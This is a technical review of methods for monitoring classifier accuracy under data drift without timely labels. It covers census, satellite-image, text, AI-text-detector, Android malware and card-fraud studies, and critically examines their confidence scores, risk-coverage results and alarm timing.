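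The differences were larger for F1. Assuming no change gave an average error of 2.53 standard errors, compared with 1.03 for CBPE and 0.90 for PAPE. Białek and colleagues adapted the difference of confidences and ATC to F1, but these versions had errors of 2.56 and 2.97, no better than assuming no change.

Białek and colleagues also sorted the chunks by how much accuracy had actually changed. When it had changed by less than two standard errors, or about 1.8 points for a classifier with 80% accuracy, assuming no change was accurate enough. This result is partly built into the comparison, because the error from assuming no change equals the change itself. It also doesn't help an operator decide when to skip the estimate, because the operator can't tell which chunks changed little without labels. The finding that PAPE's advantage was greatest for the chunks that changed most is more informative.

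### What the census test leaves open

These shifts were mild. The average change of 1.62 standard errors includes the 0.8 that chance alone would produce, and the test ended two years after the reference period. No recession or pandemic occurred between 2015 and 2018. The results support using calibrated confidence to track small changes in accuracy in a stable country, but they provide little evidence about changes like the one in Tan's mortgages, where the default rate rose more than sevenfold.

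The number of chunks also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The five classifiers for each dataset made predictions about the same people, and many of those people appear in several of the five tasks. All the chunks come from two years in one country. Three of the four authors work at NannyML, so it would be useful for researchers with no commercial interest in the results to repeat the tests, preferably with data from 2020 included.

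A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the kind of change matters as much as its size. Białek and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, where the data shift between groups such as regions or schools instead of between dates. The root-mean-square error from assuming no change was 2.92 standard errors, almost the same as for the census records. CBPE reduced it only to 2.46 and PAPE to 1.98. After the same allowance for chance, CBPE removed about a third of the avoidable squared error and PAPE about 60%. Both did worse than on the census records, even though the reference data here included labelled cases from the shifted groups. Confidence apparently reflects the changes in the census records unusually well.

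Białek and colleagues also tested the effect of chunk size for one classifier, which predicted employment in California. They estimated how well it ranked people, using chunks of 100 to 5,000 records. Every estimation method was less accurate on smaller chunks, and importance weighting lost the most accuracy. This agrees with their expectation about small samples, though it is only one case.

### Does calibration wear off with time?

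Estimating accuracy from average confidence depends on calibration, so studies that track calibration by date are relevant even if they never estimate accuracy. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three kinds of credit model on later data and found calibration errors of 7.1 to 8.1 points, so average confidence could have been wrong by up to that much. Recalibrating with labels from the later period reduced the errors to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, which suggests that most of the error came from changes in how common bad loans were and in the scale of the probabilities. A monitor without those labels could not have made this correction.

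Over shorter periods, the error can change direction instead of growing steadily. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) examined models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Its authors expected calibration to worsen with each day since training, but it didn't. In one run, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two test days and too many on the fourth. The pattern changed when training ended on a different date. The errors were small, and one model's largest overprediction was 1.1 points.

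If clicks are rare, a model predicts "no click" almost every time, so it is overconfident when it underestimates the chance of a click and underconfident when it overestimates it. Subtracting the first day's overconfidence on the fourth day would therefore have made the estimate worse. With a gap of only a few days, the day of the week may matter more than the model's age.

### Satellite photographs by year

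For images, *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a check of whether a classifier is still good enough. The check calculates 12 signals from the network's output for each image, including confidence, entropy and the gap between the two highest scores. A logistic regression, fitted on labelled images kept out of training, turns these signals into an estimated chance that the prediction is right. The check then compares the average estimate on the new images with the average on labelled test images.

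The comparison uses a non-inferiority test, a method that medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin set in advance. The filter returns "suitable" for the classifier only if the data make that assumption implausible, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A batch that is too small may fail to set off an alarm such as margin density, but with this test it leads to an inconclusive result, which is safer.

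Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on a collection of satellite photographs with 62 categories of building and land use. They trained a network on 76,863 images from the years 2002 up to 2013, and repeated the training three times. Its average accuracy on images outside the training set was as follows, with the two sets of held-out images from the training years combined:

| Year of photograph | Accuracy |
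|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 52.7% |
| 2007–2009 | 56.5% |
| 2010 | 61.8% |
| 2011 | 65.5% |
| 2012 | 63.2% |
| 2013 | 60.3% |
| 2014 | 62.4% |
| 2015 | 57.8% |
| 2016 | 55.5% |
| 2017 | 48.6% |

Accuracy was lower in 2017 than in any earlier year or group of years, but time since training is only part of the explanation. The network did worse on photographs from 2002 to 2006, which were part of its training period, than on those from 2016. Between 2016 and 2017, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.6% in Europe but rose from 53.6% to 59.5% in Asia. The share of photographs from Africa and Oceania grew from about 11% to 25%, and the network did badly on African images. Even if accuracy within each region had stayed at its 2016 level, the new mix of regions would have lowered overall accuracy by about two of the seven percentage points it fell.

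With a margin of zero, the filter checked whether accuracy on a set of images was at least as high as on the test images. For images from after the training period, it was right 91.9% of the time, and it wrongly marked the classifier as suitable in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. Accuracy fell by more than three points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter never marked the classifier as suitable in any of those. All of its mistakes were in cases where the difference in accuracy was small.

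These results don't isolate the effect of time. The experiments reuse 46 sets of images, 30 of them from after the training period. Of those 30, five cover whole years, ten cover regions across several years, and 15 cover single regions in single years. The sets overlap, and the published results combine them. The filter detected losses on later photographs, but the results don't show how well it would have done on the five whole-year sets alone.

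The filter often overestimated accuracy on the later images, and the overestimate grew with the true loss, but more slowly. This hardly matters with a margin of zero, because the estimated loss still has the right sign, but it matters more for an operator who can accept some loss. If the margin is five points, accuracy has fallen by eight, and the filter overestimates the new accuracy by four, the estimated loss is four points and a large enough batch would pass. Pouget and colleagues found more false passes of this kind with a margin of five points, and recommend correcting the margin with a small labelled sample of new data.

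### How quickly other classifiers age

Earlier benchmarks had shown that classifiers of images and text lose accuracy on later data. In one of these, Wild-Time, accuracy fell markedly for a classifier of school portraits tested on pictures from after 1970, and by roughly 20% on scientific abstracts, according to Holzinger and Colletti (2026) in *Drift Happens*. Holzinger and Colletti compared a wider range of networks. They trained each one on all data up to a given date, tested it on every later period, and repeated this for a series of dates.

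Holzinger and Colletti tested how well networks tell male from female students in portraits of 37,921 American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate on the period where their training ended, at about 93%, but averaged about 79% on later periods. A simple network with no built-in spatial structure fell only from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate networks rely on details specific to their training period, and so lose accuracy fastest.

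That conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the simple network had only 19 points above chance to lose, and it lost 7 of them, or 37%. The convolutional networks lost 14 of 43, or about 32%. By this measure, the simple network lost slightly more. Both percentages are averages over gaps that are often decades long, so they don't apply to a classifier replaced every year or two.

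Text classifiers declined much less on later data. For scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 in seven subject categories, most networks started with an AUC of 97% to 98% and lost about 3 points on later papers. But all these networks used the output of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, or a similar pretrained model. A classifier with a training cutoff of 2005 therefore had indirect access to the vocabulary of later years. Holzinger and Colletti suggest this as a reason for the small loss. Tests in date order that use pretrained models generally have this weakness, because the pretrained model can still provide information about later language when the later labels are hidden.

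*Drift Happens* measures accuracy and related scores, not confidence. The portraits would be a good test of a confidence check because they have exact dates, complete labels and a large drop in accuracy. The accuracy figures don't show whether the convolutional networks' confidence fell as hairstyles changed, or stayed high as they misclassified long-haired boys of the 1970s as girls.

### Confidence and accuracy side by side

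Outside malware detection, published studies that follow both confidence and accuracy through time are scarce. For text, Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, come closest. They applied three ready-made models that judge whether a post is positive or negative to 9,874 tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic and 2,405 Reddit posts about the 2020 American election. The largest falls were:

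| Posts | Largest fall in accuracy | Largest fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic tweets | 23.4% | 13.1% |
| Election posts | 15.6% | 7.7% |

Bansal and Gangwani write that the fall in confidence correlates strongly with the fall in accuracy, but they give no figure. The correlation they do report, −0.82, is between confidence and entropy, which would be closely related even if neither had anything to do with accuracy. They also don't establish that confidence and accuracy fell most at the same time.

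Chance could account for much of the fall in accuracy. The paper dates the tweets from January to June 2020, or about 54 a day. At an average accuracy of 73%, the accuracy on 54 tweets has a standard deviation of 6 points. If the falls are between single days, the worst of about 180 days would typically be 16 points below average even if the classifier's underlying accuracy never changed. Elsewhere the paper refers to more than 390 days, and with the same tweets spread over 390 days, the worst day would typically be about 26 points below average. The study is therefore weak evidence that confidence falls along with accuracy, and no evidence of how closely the two are related.

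### A change of source in financial text

More studies compare confidence across sources of text than across dates. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings to the American securities regulator, then tested them on other filings, financial news and tweets on general topics. The collections also differ in date, but the study can't separate the effect of time from the effects of the source, the topic or the people who labelled the text.

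One model was a version of BERT, an older language model that assigns a class to each word. Its F1 fell from 70% on filings to 38% on news and 24% on tweets. Its confidence was excellent at ranking errors on filings, with a failure AUROC of 0.92, but the AUROC fell to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets. Its calibration error did not get worse, at 10 points on filings and 7 on the other two sources. On news, its average confidence over the names it marked would therefore have been within about 7 points of the share that were correct, 39%. The scores would have given a reviewer little help in finding which of those names were wrong. They also give no direct information about names the model missed, which on news were more than 60% of all names.

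The other models write out their answers as structured text, so there are several ways to measure their confidence. The probability of the whole answer ranked errors best on filings, but it includes brackets, quotation marks and other parts of the format, which the model gets right on any text. On tweets, the smaller model's average probability was above 0.9 even for wrong answers, and about 95% of sentences contained an error. Counting only the words of the name raised the failure AUROC on tweets from 0.63 to 0.72.

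Zheng and colleagues also had the model answer five times with some randomness, and used the share of answers that contained a given name as its confidence in that name. This was much better calibrated, with errors of 10 to 12 points on all three sources. But on news and tweets, higher confidence no longer went with higher accuracy among the names with the highest confidence, where the model could repeat the same mistake every time.

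These scores were less useful the further the text was from the training data. If the smaller model answered only for the 40% of filing sentences where it was most confident, the share with an error fell from 34% to below 2%. On news, the share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, and only if the model left most sentences to a person. On tweets, the model had no reliable group of answers large enough to be useful. Confidence scores could become equally unhelpful as a classifier ages, but this study does not show how long that would take.

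### Detectors and the models they have not seen

Detectors of machine-written text have to handle output from new language models every few months, and each model has a known release date. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 23 language model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

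Detectors caught nearly all of a version's rewrites when they had trained on rewrites by that version. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%. Detection rates dropped suddenly at certain releases rather than declining gradually over time. The drops were largest where the new version's word choice differed most from its predecessors'.

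Suppose half of the abstracts that a journal receives are rewrites, and its detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its accuracy is 99%. If all the authors who use a language model then switch to Muse-Glimmer, accuracy falls to about 51%, and the share of flagged abstracts falls from 50% to 2.4%. An editor would notice the drop in flagged abstracts, but might conclude that authors had stopped using language models.

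Confidence would reveal the failure if many of the missed rewrites scored just below the threshold, but not if they scored like typical human abstracts, as with the fraudsters who imitate ordinary purchases. Nakajima and Mizuno report catch rates, which can't distinguish these cases. Measuring the scores of the missed rewrites would show which case holds, since the true author of every abstract is known.

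The loss of accuracy also depends on the detector. Version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial detector, missed 80% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites but only 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites, the other set on which the trained detectors had failed. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written.

Text from newer language models is not always harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its detectors did better on text from newer models, probably because its training data contained few examples from small, old ones. When language models act as detectors, their own generation seems to matter more than the generation of the model that wrote the text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared three generations and found that the newest detectors did much better than the older ones on text from every generation, though they were least accurate on the newest text. The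 middle generation's accuracy also fell, from about 62% on text by its own and the oldest generation to 58% on text by the newest.

For current models, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found no sign of lower accuracy over the short gaps it could test. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified who wrote 200 stories from after their training cutoffs about as well as they did for the other fiction in the study. Changing every year mentioned in a set of dated documents to 2026 made no difference to their predictions. The study also ran five detectors on 1,000 news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026. One of them flagged all 188 articles that Pangram 4.1 labels as machine-written, and 5% of the 812 that it labels as human. These figures measure agreement between two detectors, which would stay high even if both mistook a new model's writing for human writing.

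## Android malware followed for thirty months

Malware is a hard case for a confidence check because some of its writers make it look harmless. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) argues that malware writers who want to keep making money have to evade app stores, antivirus companies and users, so they disguise old programs and look for new ways to attack. Harmless programs also change as their developers update them. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 on new apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

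Some behaviour is suspicious only in context. A messaging app has good reason to read the user's contacts, but a torch app has little. If a new malicious app has the same recorded features as harmless ones, a classifier will label it harmless with high confidence, as in the example of fraudsters who imitate ordinary purchases.

### From TESSERACT to CADE

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of the early published success in detecting Android malware, with F1 scores of up to 0.99, came from ignoring the apps' dates. It tested two detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malicious. Drebin is a linear classifier that checks which permissions, functions and web addresses an app contains, and MaMaDroid models how an app's functions call each other. With random splits into training and test data, their F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When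 they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts members of each family in both the training and test data.

The share of malware also affects F1. When 90% of the apps in both sets were malicious, Drebin's F1 was 0.94 even in date order, but a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95.

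A year earlier, *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a way to detect that a classifier is ageing before its performance drops. It gives each prediction a credibility score. If the classifier labels a new app malicious, the prediction's credibility is the share of known malicious apps that fit the malicious class no better than the new app does. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, fit can be measured by distance from the decision boundary. A credibility of 0.03 then means that 97% of the known malicious apps are further from the boundary than the new one. Credibility is therefore a version of the margin, scaled separately for each class.

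Barbero and colleagues found the original tests of Transcend too easy because they combined two collections of apps, and the new apps differed from the training apps much more than they would after a natural change. For a harder test of their own version, Transcendent, they trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it over 48 months without updating it. Its average F1 was 0.48 on all apps and 0.83 on those that remained after they withheld apps with low credibility. Withholding apps by the classifier's plain output probabilities raised F1 only from 0.46 to 0.53.

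The F1 on the apps withheld for low credibility was zero in two of the three versions of the method. This means that none of those apps was malware that Drebin had correctly detected. Many could still have been harmless apps that Drebin had classified correctly, because F1 doesn't count those. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have been wrong about every withheld app, but a score of zero doesn't establish this.

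Yang, Guo and colleagues argue in *CADE* that output probabilities are misleading for new malware families, because an app from a new family may fit none of the known classes. CADE trains a neural network to place apps of the same class close together and apps of different classes far apart. It scores a new app by how unusual its distance from the nearest class centre is. In tests on Android malware and network attacks, it detected samples from unseen classes with an average F1 of at least 0.96.

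Those tests mainly involved sorting attacks into types. Chen and colleagues applied CADE to collections of mostly harmless apps, and about half the apps from one new family ended up inside or near the harmless group. Their own detector, the hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC), also keeps malicious apps of different families fairly close together. Its uncertainty score, the pseudo-loss, is high when an app is far from labelled apps of its predicted class or close to apps of the other class.

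### Sixteen scores on the same apps

Each of these methods uses a score to pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested how well such scores do this over time in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, and have since extended the study. Their framework, AURORA, simulates a detector whose operator can label only a few apps each month. Operators usually face this limit, since the security company Kaspersky alone counted 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025.

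The main test uses Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 apps that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. An app counts as malicious if at least two antivirus programs flag it. The test works as follows:

1. Train each classifier on the 67,953 apps from 2021, with all their labels.
2. In each month from January 2022, classify the new apps and record a confidence score for each.
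3. Reveal the labels of 400 apps with low confidence, and update the classifier with them.
4. Use the remaining labels only to evaluate the predictions and scores.

Herzog and colleagues used the first six months to set thresholds. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024 and are averages over five runs. They tested ten classifiers, scoring HCC and CADE both by plain confidence and by each method's own measure, and added four versions of Transcendent, for sixteen scores in all.

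### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as an operator withholds more of the least confident predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions the operator keeps, and risk is the share of those that are wrong.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, two of them wrong, and different confidence scores rank them from most to least confident. A perfect score ranks the errors 9th and 10th. Score A ranks them 5th and 6th, and score B ranks them 1st and 10th.

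| Coverage | Risk, perfect score | Risk, score A | Risk, score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Scores A and B both have a failure AUROC of 0.5, because under each score the wrong prediction has lower confidence in eight of the 16 possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction. But the prediction with the highest confidence under score B is wrong, so it stays in the kept set however many other predictions the operator withholds.

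The area under the curve, which is the risk averaged over all ten levels of coverage, is 0.03 for the perfect score, 0.15 for A and 0.30 for B. Herzog and colleagues use the excess over the perfect score, here 0.12 for A and 0.27 for B, as their main measure of ranking.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real curve and the perfect one into five parts. Some of the gap comes from outcomes that the inputs cannot determine, some from the limits of the classifier, and some from ranking error. Small samples and changes in the data can widen it further.

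### How many errors had low confidence

On average, 400 apps were 11.7% of a month's arrivals, so 400 chosen at random would contain 11.7% of the errors. All sixteen scores did better. The 400 apps with the lowest confidence contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of the errors, depending on the score. The table shows nine of the scores. DeepDrebin is a neural network with the same kind of inputs as Drebin. The DRMD detector, from *DRMD* (2025), is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. The last column gives the change in F1, in percentage points, when the operator withholds uncertain apps.

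| Classifier and score | F1 | Errors among the 400 least confident | Failure AUROC, first and last six months | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, margin | 30.4% | 29.7% | 0.67, 0.65 | −7.3 |
| DeepDrebin, confidence | 38.5% | 30.3% | 0.72, 0.65 | −7.4 |
| Random forest, confidence | 37.8% | 29.6% | 0.72, 0.64 | −13.0 |
| DRMD, confidence | 43.5% | 30.6% | 0.74, 0.62 | +0.1 |
| HCC, confidence | 39.1% | 27.4% | 0.64, 0.65 | −13.3 |
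| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 17.2% | 0.62, 0.48 | +4.1 |
| CADE, confidence | 38.3% | 21.4% | 0.54, 0.59 | −35.5 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 18.0% | 0.56, 0.51 | +4.2 |
| Transcendent with DeepDrebin | 38.4% | 26.7% | 0.71, 0.61 | +7.0 |

Drebin's confidence score is an app's distance from the decision boundary, the simplest form of the check. The 400 apps with the lowest confidence scores contained about 2.5 times as many errors as a random 400 would have. For HCC and CADE, the more elaborate scores did worse than the same classifiers' plain confidence.

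Under every score, fewer than a third of the errors were still among the 400 least confident apps. An analyst who checked Drebin's 400 would have missed about 70% of its mistakes. The typical error rate was about 8.1% over all apps and 2.5 times that, or roughly 20%, among the least confident, so about four out of five predictions the analyst checked would have been correct.

### Errors at the highest confidence

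DeepDrebin got 8.1% of all its predictions wrong, compared with 3.9% of its most confident quarter and 4.6% of its most confident half. An operator who acted only on these confident predictions would therefore have made mistakes much less often.

DRMD had the highest F1, but 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, compared with 5.5% of its most confident 10%. A single figure such as failure AUROC can easily hide this problem at the very top of the ranking. In a month with 3,000 new apps, about four of the 30 most confident predictions would be wrong.

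CADE's distance score did worse. Of the 1% of predictions it rated most typical of a known class, 16.8% were wrong, and the error rate stayed above that of a random selection until coverage reached about 35%. Yang and colleagues had designed the score to find new malware far from all class centres. On Hypercube, Herzog and colleagues found the errors concentrated at ordinary distances. One would expect this if new malware landed in the harmless group, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test.

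### Why withholding uncertain apps can lower F1

Herzog and colleagues also tested the effect of withholding uncertain predictions. Before each month, they set a threshold that would have withheld predictions for an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. For nine of the sixteen scores, F1 was lower on the remaining apps than on all apps.

This can happen even if the withheld apps contain far more than their share of errors. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It catches 45 of the malicious apps, misses 55 and raises 15 false alarms, for a total of 70 errors. The operator can withhold either of two batches of 100 apps. The first comes from both sides of the threshold and contains 20 correct detections, 10 false alarms, 10 missed malicious apps and 60 correctly cleared apps. The second contains only apps that the detector called harmless, 10 of which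 are malicious.

| Apps kept | Detections | False alarms | Missed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 45 | 15 | 55 | 93.0% | 56% |
| 900, without the first batch | 25 | 5 | 45 | 94.4% | 50% |
| 900, without the second batch | 45 | 15 | 45 | 93.3% | 60% |

The first batch contains 20 of the 70 errors (29%), and removing it raises accuracy. But it also contains 20 of the 45 detections, so removing it lowers F1, which doesn't count the harmless apps that the detector correctly clears. The second batch contains half as many errors and no detections, so removing it raises F1.

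HCC's two scores show a similar contrast when applied to the same predictions. The 400 apps ranked least certain by plain confidence included more errors than the 400 ranked least certain by pseudo-loss (27.4% against 17.2%). But withholding apps by plain confidence lowered F1 by 13.3 points, while withholding them by pseudo-loss raised it by 4.1. The comparison is not exact, because more apps were withheld under pseudo-loss, an average of 16.2% a month against 10.2%.

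Withholding apps can still help when it lowers F1 on the kept ones, if analysts check the withheld apps. Suppose that in the example they classify all 100 correctly. With the first batch, the operator then has 55 detections, 5 false alarms and 45 misses, for an F1 of 69%. With the second, the detections and misses are the same but there are 15 false alarms, so F1 is 65%. The first batch gives the better result after review, even though removing it lowered F1 on the kept apps. Herzog and colleagues likewise warn that F1 on kept apps does not measure detection after review. The nine negative results are therefore more a warning to operators who discard or indefinitely delay uncertain cases than evidence that low confidence fails to indicate errors.

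The four versions of Transcendent gained the most from withholding, between 6.0 and 7.0 points, although they ranked errors only about as well as Drebin and DeepDrebin did on their own. Credibility mostly preserves the order of the margins within each predicted class but changes how apps in different classes compare. Withholding fewer correct detections is therefore a likely reason for the gain, though Transcendent's classifiers also trained on different labels. The gain was much smaller than the 35 points in Barbero and colleagues' test, which used labelled data to choose thresholds.

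### Rankings that wear off

Every classifier's F1 fell over the 30 months despite the monthly updates. The decline was between 0.81 and 1.61 points a month, and the trend was downward in all five runs. Failure AUROC also tended to fall for 13 of the 16 scores.

The failure AUROC of HCC's pseudo-loss fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six. By then, the pseudo-loss rated a wrong prediction as more certain than a right one slightly more than half the time. HCC's plain confidence, applied to the same predictions, went from 0.64 to 0.65, so the errors could still be ranked and the drop came from the pseudo-loss itself. Drebin's margin went only from 0.67 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 fell by about 1.3 points a month. Near the end, the least confident apps would still have been worth checking first, but the detector was much worse.

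The ranking can also deteriorate while the classifier improves. On AndroZoo, an older dataset, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by about 1.8 points a month over the 17 months to November 2021, with only 50 new labels a month. Its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 in the first six months to 0.46 in the last six, so low confidence was no longer a sign of errors, and an operator who followed only F1 would have missed the change.

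This may have happened because the new labels went to the apps the classifier was least confident about, so the updates corrected mistakes there and left the confident mistakes in place. But Drebin also received labels for the apps it was least confident about, and its failure AUROC was 0.83 in both periods. The number of labels also seems to matter, since DeepDrebin's failure AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 with 400 labels a month.

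### Milder results on older datasets

Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older datasets. The table compares Drebin's results, again with 400 labels a month:

| Dataset | Months evaluated | F1 | Errors among the 400 least confident | Share expected by chance | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 30 | 30.4% | 29.7% | 11.7% | 0.67, 0.65 |
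| AndroZoo | 17 | 71.5% | 84.9% | 37.0% | 0.86, 0.89 |
| APIGraph | 65 | 88.7% | 69.9% | 11.8% | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Transcendent | 35 | 83.2% | 52.1% | 15.4% | 0.80, 0.72 |

On APIGraph, the apps that Drebin classified with the least confidence contained almost six times as many errors as chance would predict, and F1 hardly changed in more than five years. The distance from the boundary was a much better guide there than on Hypercube. On the same apps, however, CADE's plain confidence had a failure AUROC of about 0.3 throughout, and the 400 apps with the lowest confidence contained only 8.0% of the errors, fewer than 400 randomly chosen apps would have.

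How researchers collected the apps may explain part of the difference between datasets. Chow and colleagues note that APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus programs flag it, which may leave out malware that is hard to recognise. The Transcendent dataset requires four, and orders apps by a creation date stored in the app, which an attacker can change. In 2025, Chow and colleagues drew a new sample of apps from the same years. Its mix of malware differed from that of a sample of what was available in 2019, partly because old malware had reappeared.

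Hypercube instead uses the date an app appeared in the Google Play store, which is closer to what a store's detector would face. Its results therefore deserve more weight than those from the older datasets. But it labels an app as malware when as few as two antivirus programs flag it, and some apps with only two flags may be harmless. A classifier that confidently and correctly cleared one of these apps would be marked wrong. It is unclear how many of the high-confidence errors arose this way.

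### Monthly labels and the share of uncertain apps

These classifiers received 400 correct labels every month without delay. A mortgage lender that waits two years for outcomes would not have such recent labels. In Chen and colleagues' seven-year test, a malware classifier without updates missed an average of 38% of malicious apps, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of updating. The rankings in Herzog and colleagues' study might therefore have deteriorated faster without new labels. Barbero and colleagues' test of a classifier left without updates for 48 months is closer to the lender's situation, and plain probabilities helped little there.

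Herzog and colleagues tested how well confidence ranks errors within a month. They did not use average confidence to estimate a month's accuracy, so their results don't directly support or refute that method. One of their comparisons is relevant to alarms that count cases near the threshold. They used scores from the first half of 2022 to set a limit that would have withheld 400 apps a month, then left it unchanged. Fewer apps arrived in later months, so the limit would have withheld about 300 a month if the mix of scores had stayed the same. The average was only 184 for Drebin and 104 for DeepDrebin.

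The share of apps close to the boundary therefore shrank while F1 was falling. An operator who expected a failing classifier to make more uncertain predictions would have concluded that these two were improving. An alarm for changes in either direction, like the one in Menelaus, might have gone off, but it would not have shown whether the classifier was getting better or worse. Other scores moved the opposite way. The random forest withheld 415 apps a month, and HCC's pseudo-loss withheld 1,159.

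The monthly updates complicate this comparison because each month's scores came from a slightly different classifier. New training data can make a classifier more confident even if the incoming apps stay the same. In addition, the downward trend was in F1, which can fall while accuracy stays the same. The 30 months of Hypercube labels would be enough to compare average confidence with accuracy directly, using one fixed classifier.

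## Fraud and hospital systems whose outcomes arrive late

The malware classifiers in the previous section received correct labels every month for the 400 apps they were least confident about. The operator of a card-fraud classifier also gets some labels quickly, but mostly for transactions with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The other labels arrive weeks or months later, or never.

### How fraud labels arrive

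*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how card fraud is detected, with help from a company that runs a detection system. Fixed rules block obviously fraudulent payments. A classifier scores the authorised payments, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. In the study's experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day, while the larger of its two datasets contains about 185,000 transactions a day. Every other transaction stays unlabelled until the cardholder disputes it or enough time has passed (a month, for example) for the company to assume that it was genuine.

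The early labels are therefore a biased sample. If 40 of the 100 cards are compromised, the operator learns that 40% of the alerts were right, but learns very little about frauds that the classifier confidently cleared. Also checking some low-scoring transactions would help, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because each such check would leave a high-risk card unchecked.

Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem, because some labels never arrive and some that do are wrong. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for a month with 10,000 frauds. Card issuers decline 4,000 of them, so nobody confirms that they were frauds. Another 2,000 go unreported because the amounts are small or the cardholders don't notice, and 1,500 reports arrive too late for the next round of training. Of the 2,500 labels that remain, about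 200 are wrong.

The late reports eventually arrive, but the 2,000 unreported frauds stay in the records as genuine payments. This affects any confidence check calibrated on those records. If 30% of the transactions with a certain score are fraudulent and a third of those frauds go unreported, calibration will set the score to 20%. Average confidence then estimates how often the predictions will agree with the records, not how often they are right.

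### PRODEM, a model that predicts another model's errors

Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, all of whom work at Mastercard, tested a monitor called PRODEM on nine months of data from a payment network. One dataset has over 3 million card transactions a month, and the other has about 5 million accounts. PRODEM works as follows:

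1. Train a fraud classifier on the first two months, and leave it unchanged.
2. Train a neural network on the third month to estimate, from the same inputs, the probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong. The network also learns to reproduce the classifier's raw score.
3. In each of the next six months, count a prediction as wrong if its estimated probability of error is above a cut-off, and fill in a confusion matrix from these counts.
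4. Raise an alarm if the share of fraud detected, by value, drops below 75% of its starting level, or if false alarms rise above 125% of theirs.

Sethi and colleagues compared PRODEM with two simple rules. One flags predictions with a confidence below 0.7 and the other flags those with an entropy above 0.8. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for transactions and the second for accounts:

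| Method | Flagged predictions that were wrong | Wrong predictions that were flagged | Month of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.7 | 43%, 42% | 37%, 41% | 6, 5 |
| Entropy above 0.8 | 51%, 45% | 48%, 49% | 5, 5 |
| PRODEM | 66%, 68% | 64%, 65% | 4, 4 |

Low confidence was somewhat useful for finding errors. Fewer than 1% of the cases are fraud, so a flagged group in which two in five predictions are wrong probably has a much higher error rate than average. But most of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.7. The confidence alarm also came one or two months after PRODEM's, about as late as the alarms from two tests for changes in the inputs.

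A warning in month 5 is more useful the longer labels take to arrive. The labels for month 4 are already complete by then if they take one month, but not until month 10 if they take six. Solozobov notes that payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more when evaluating it, so even the later alarm could save time.

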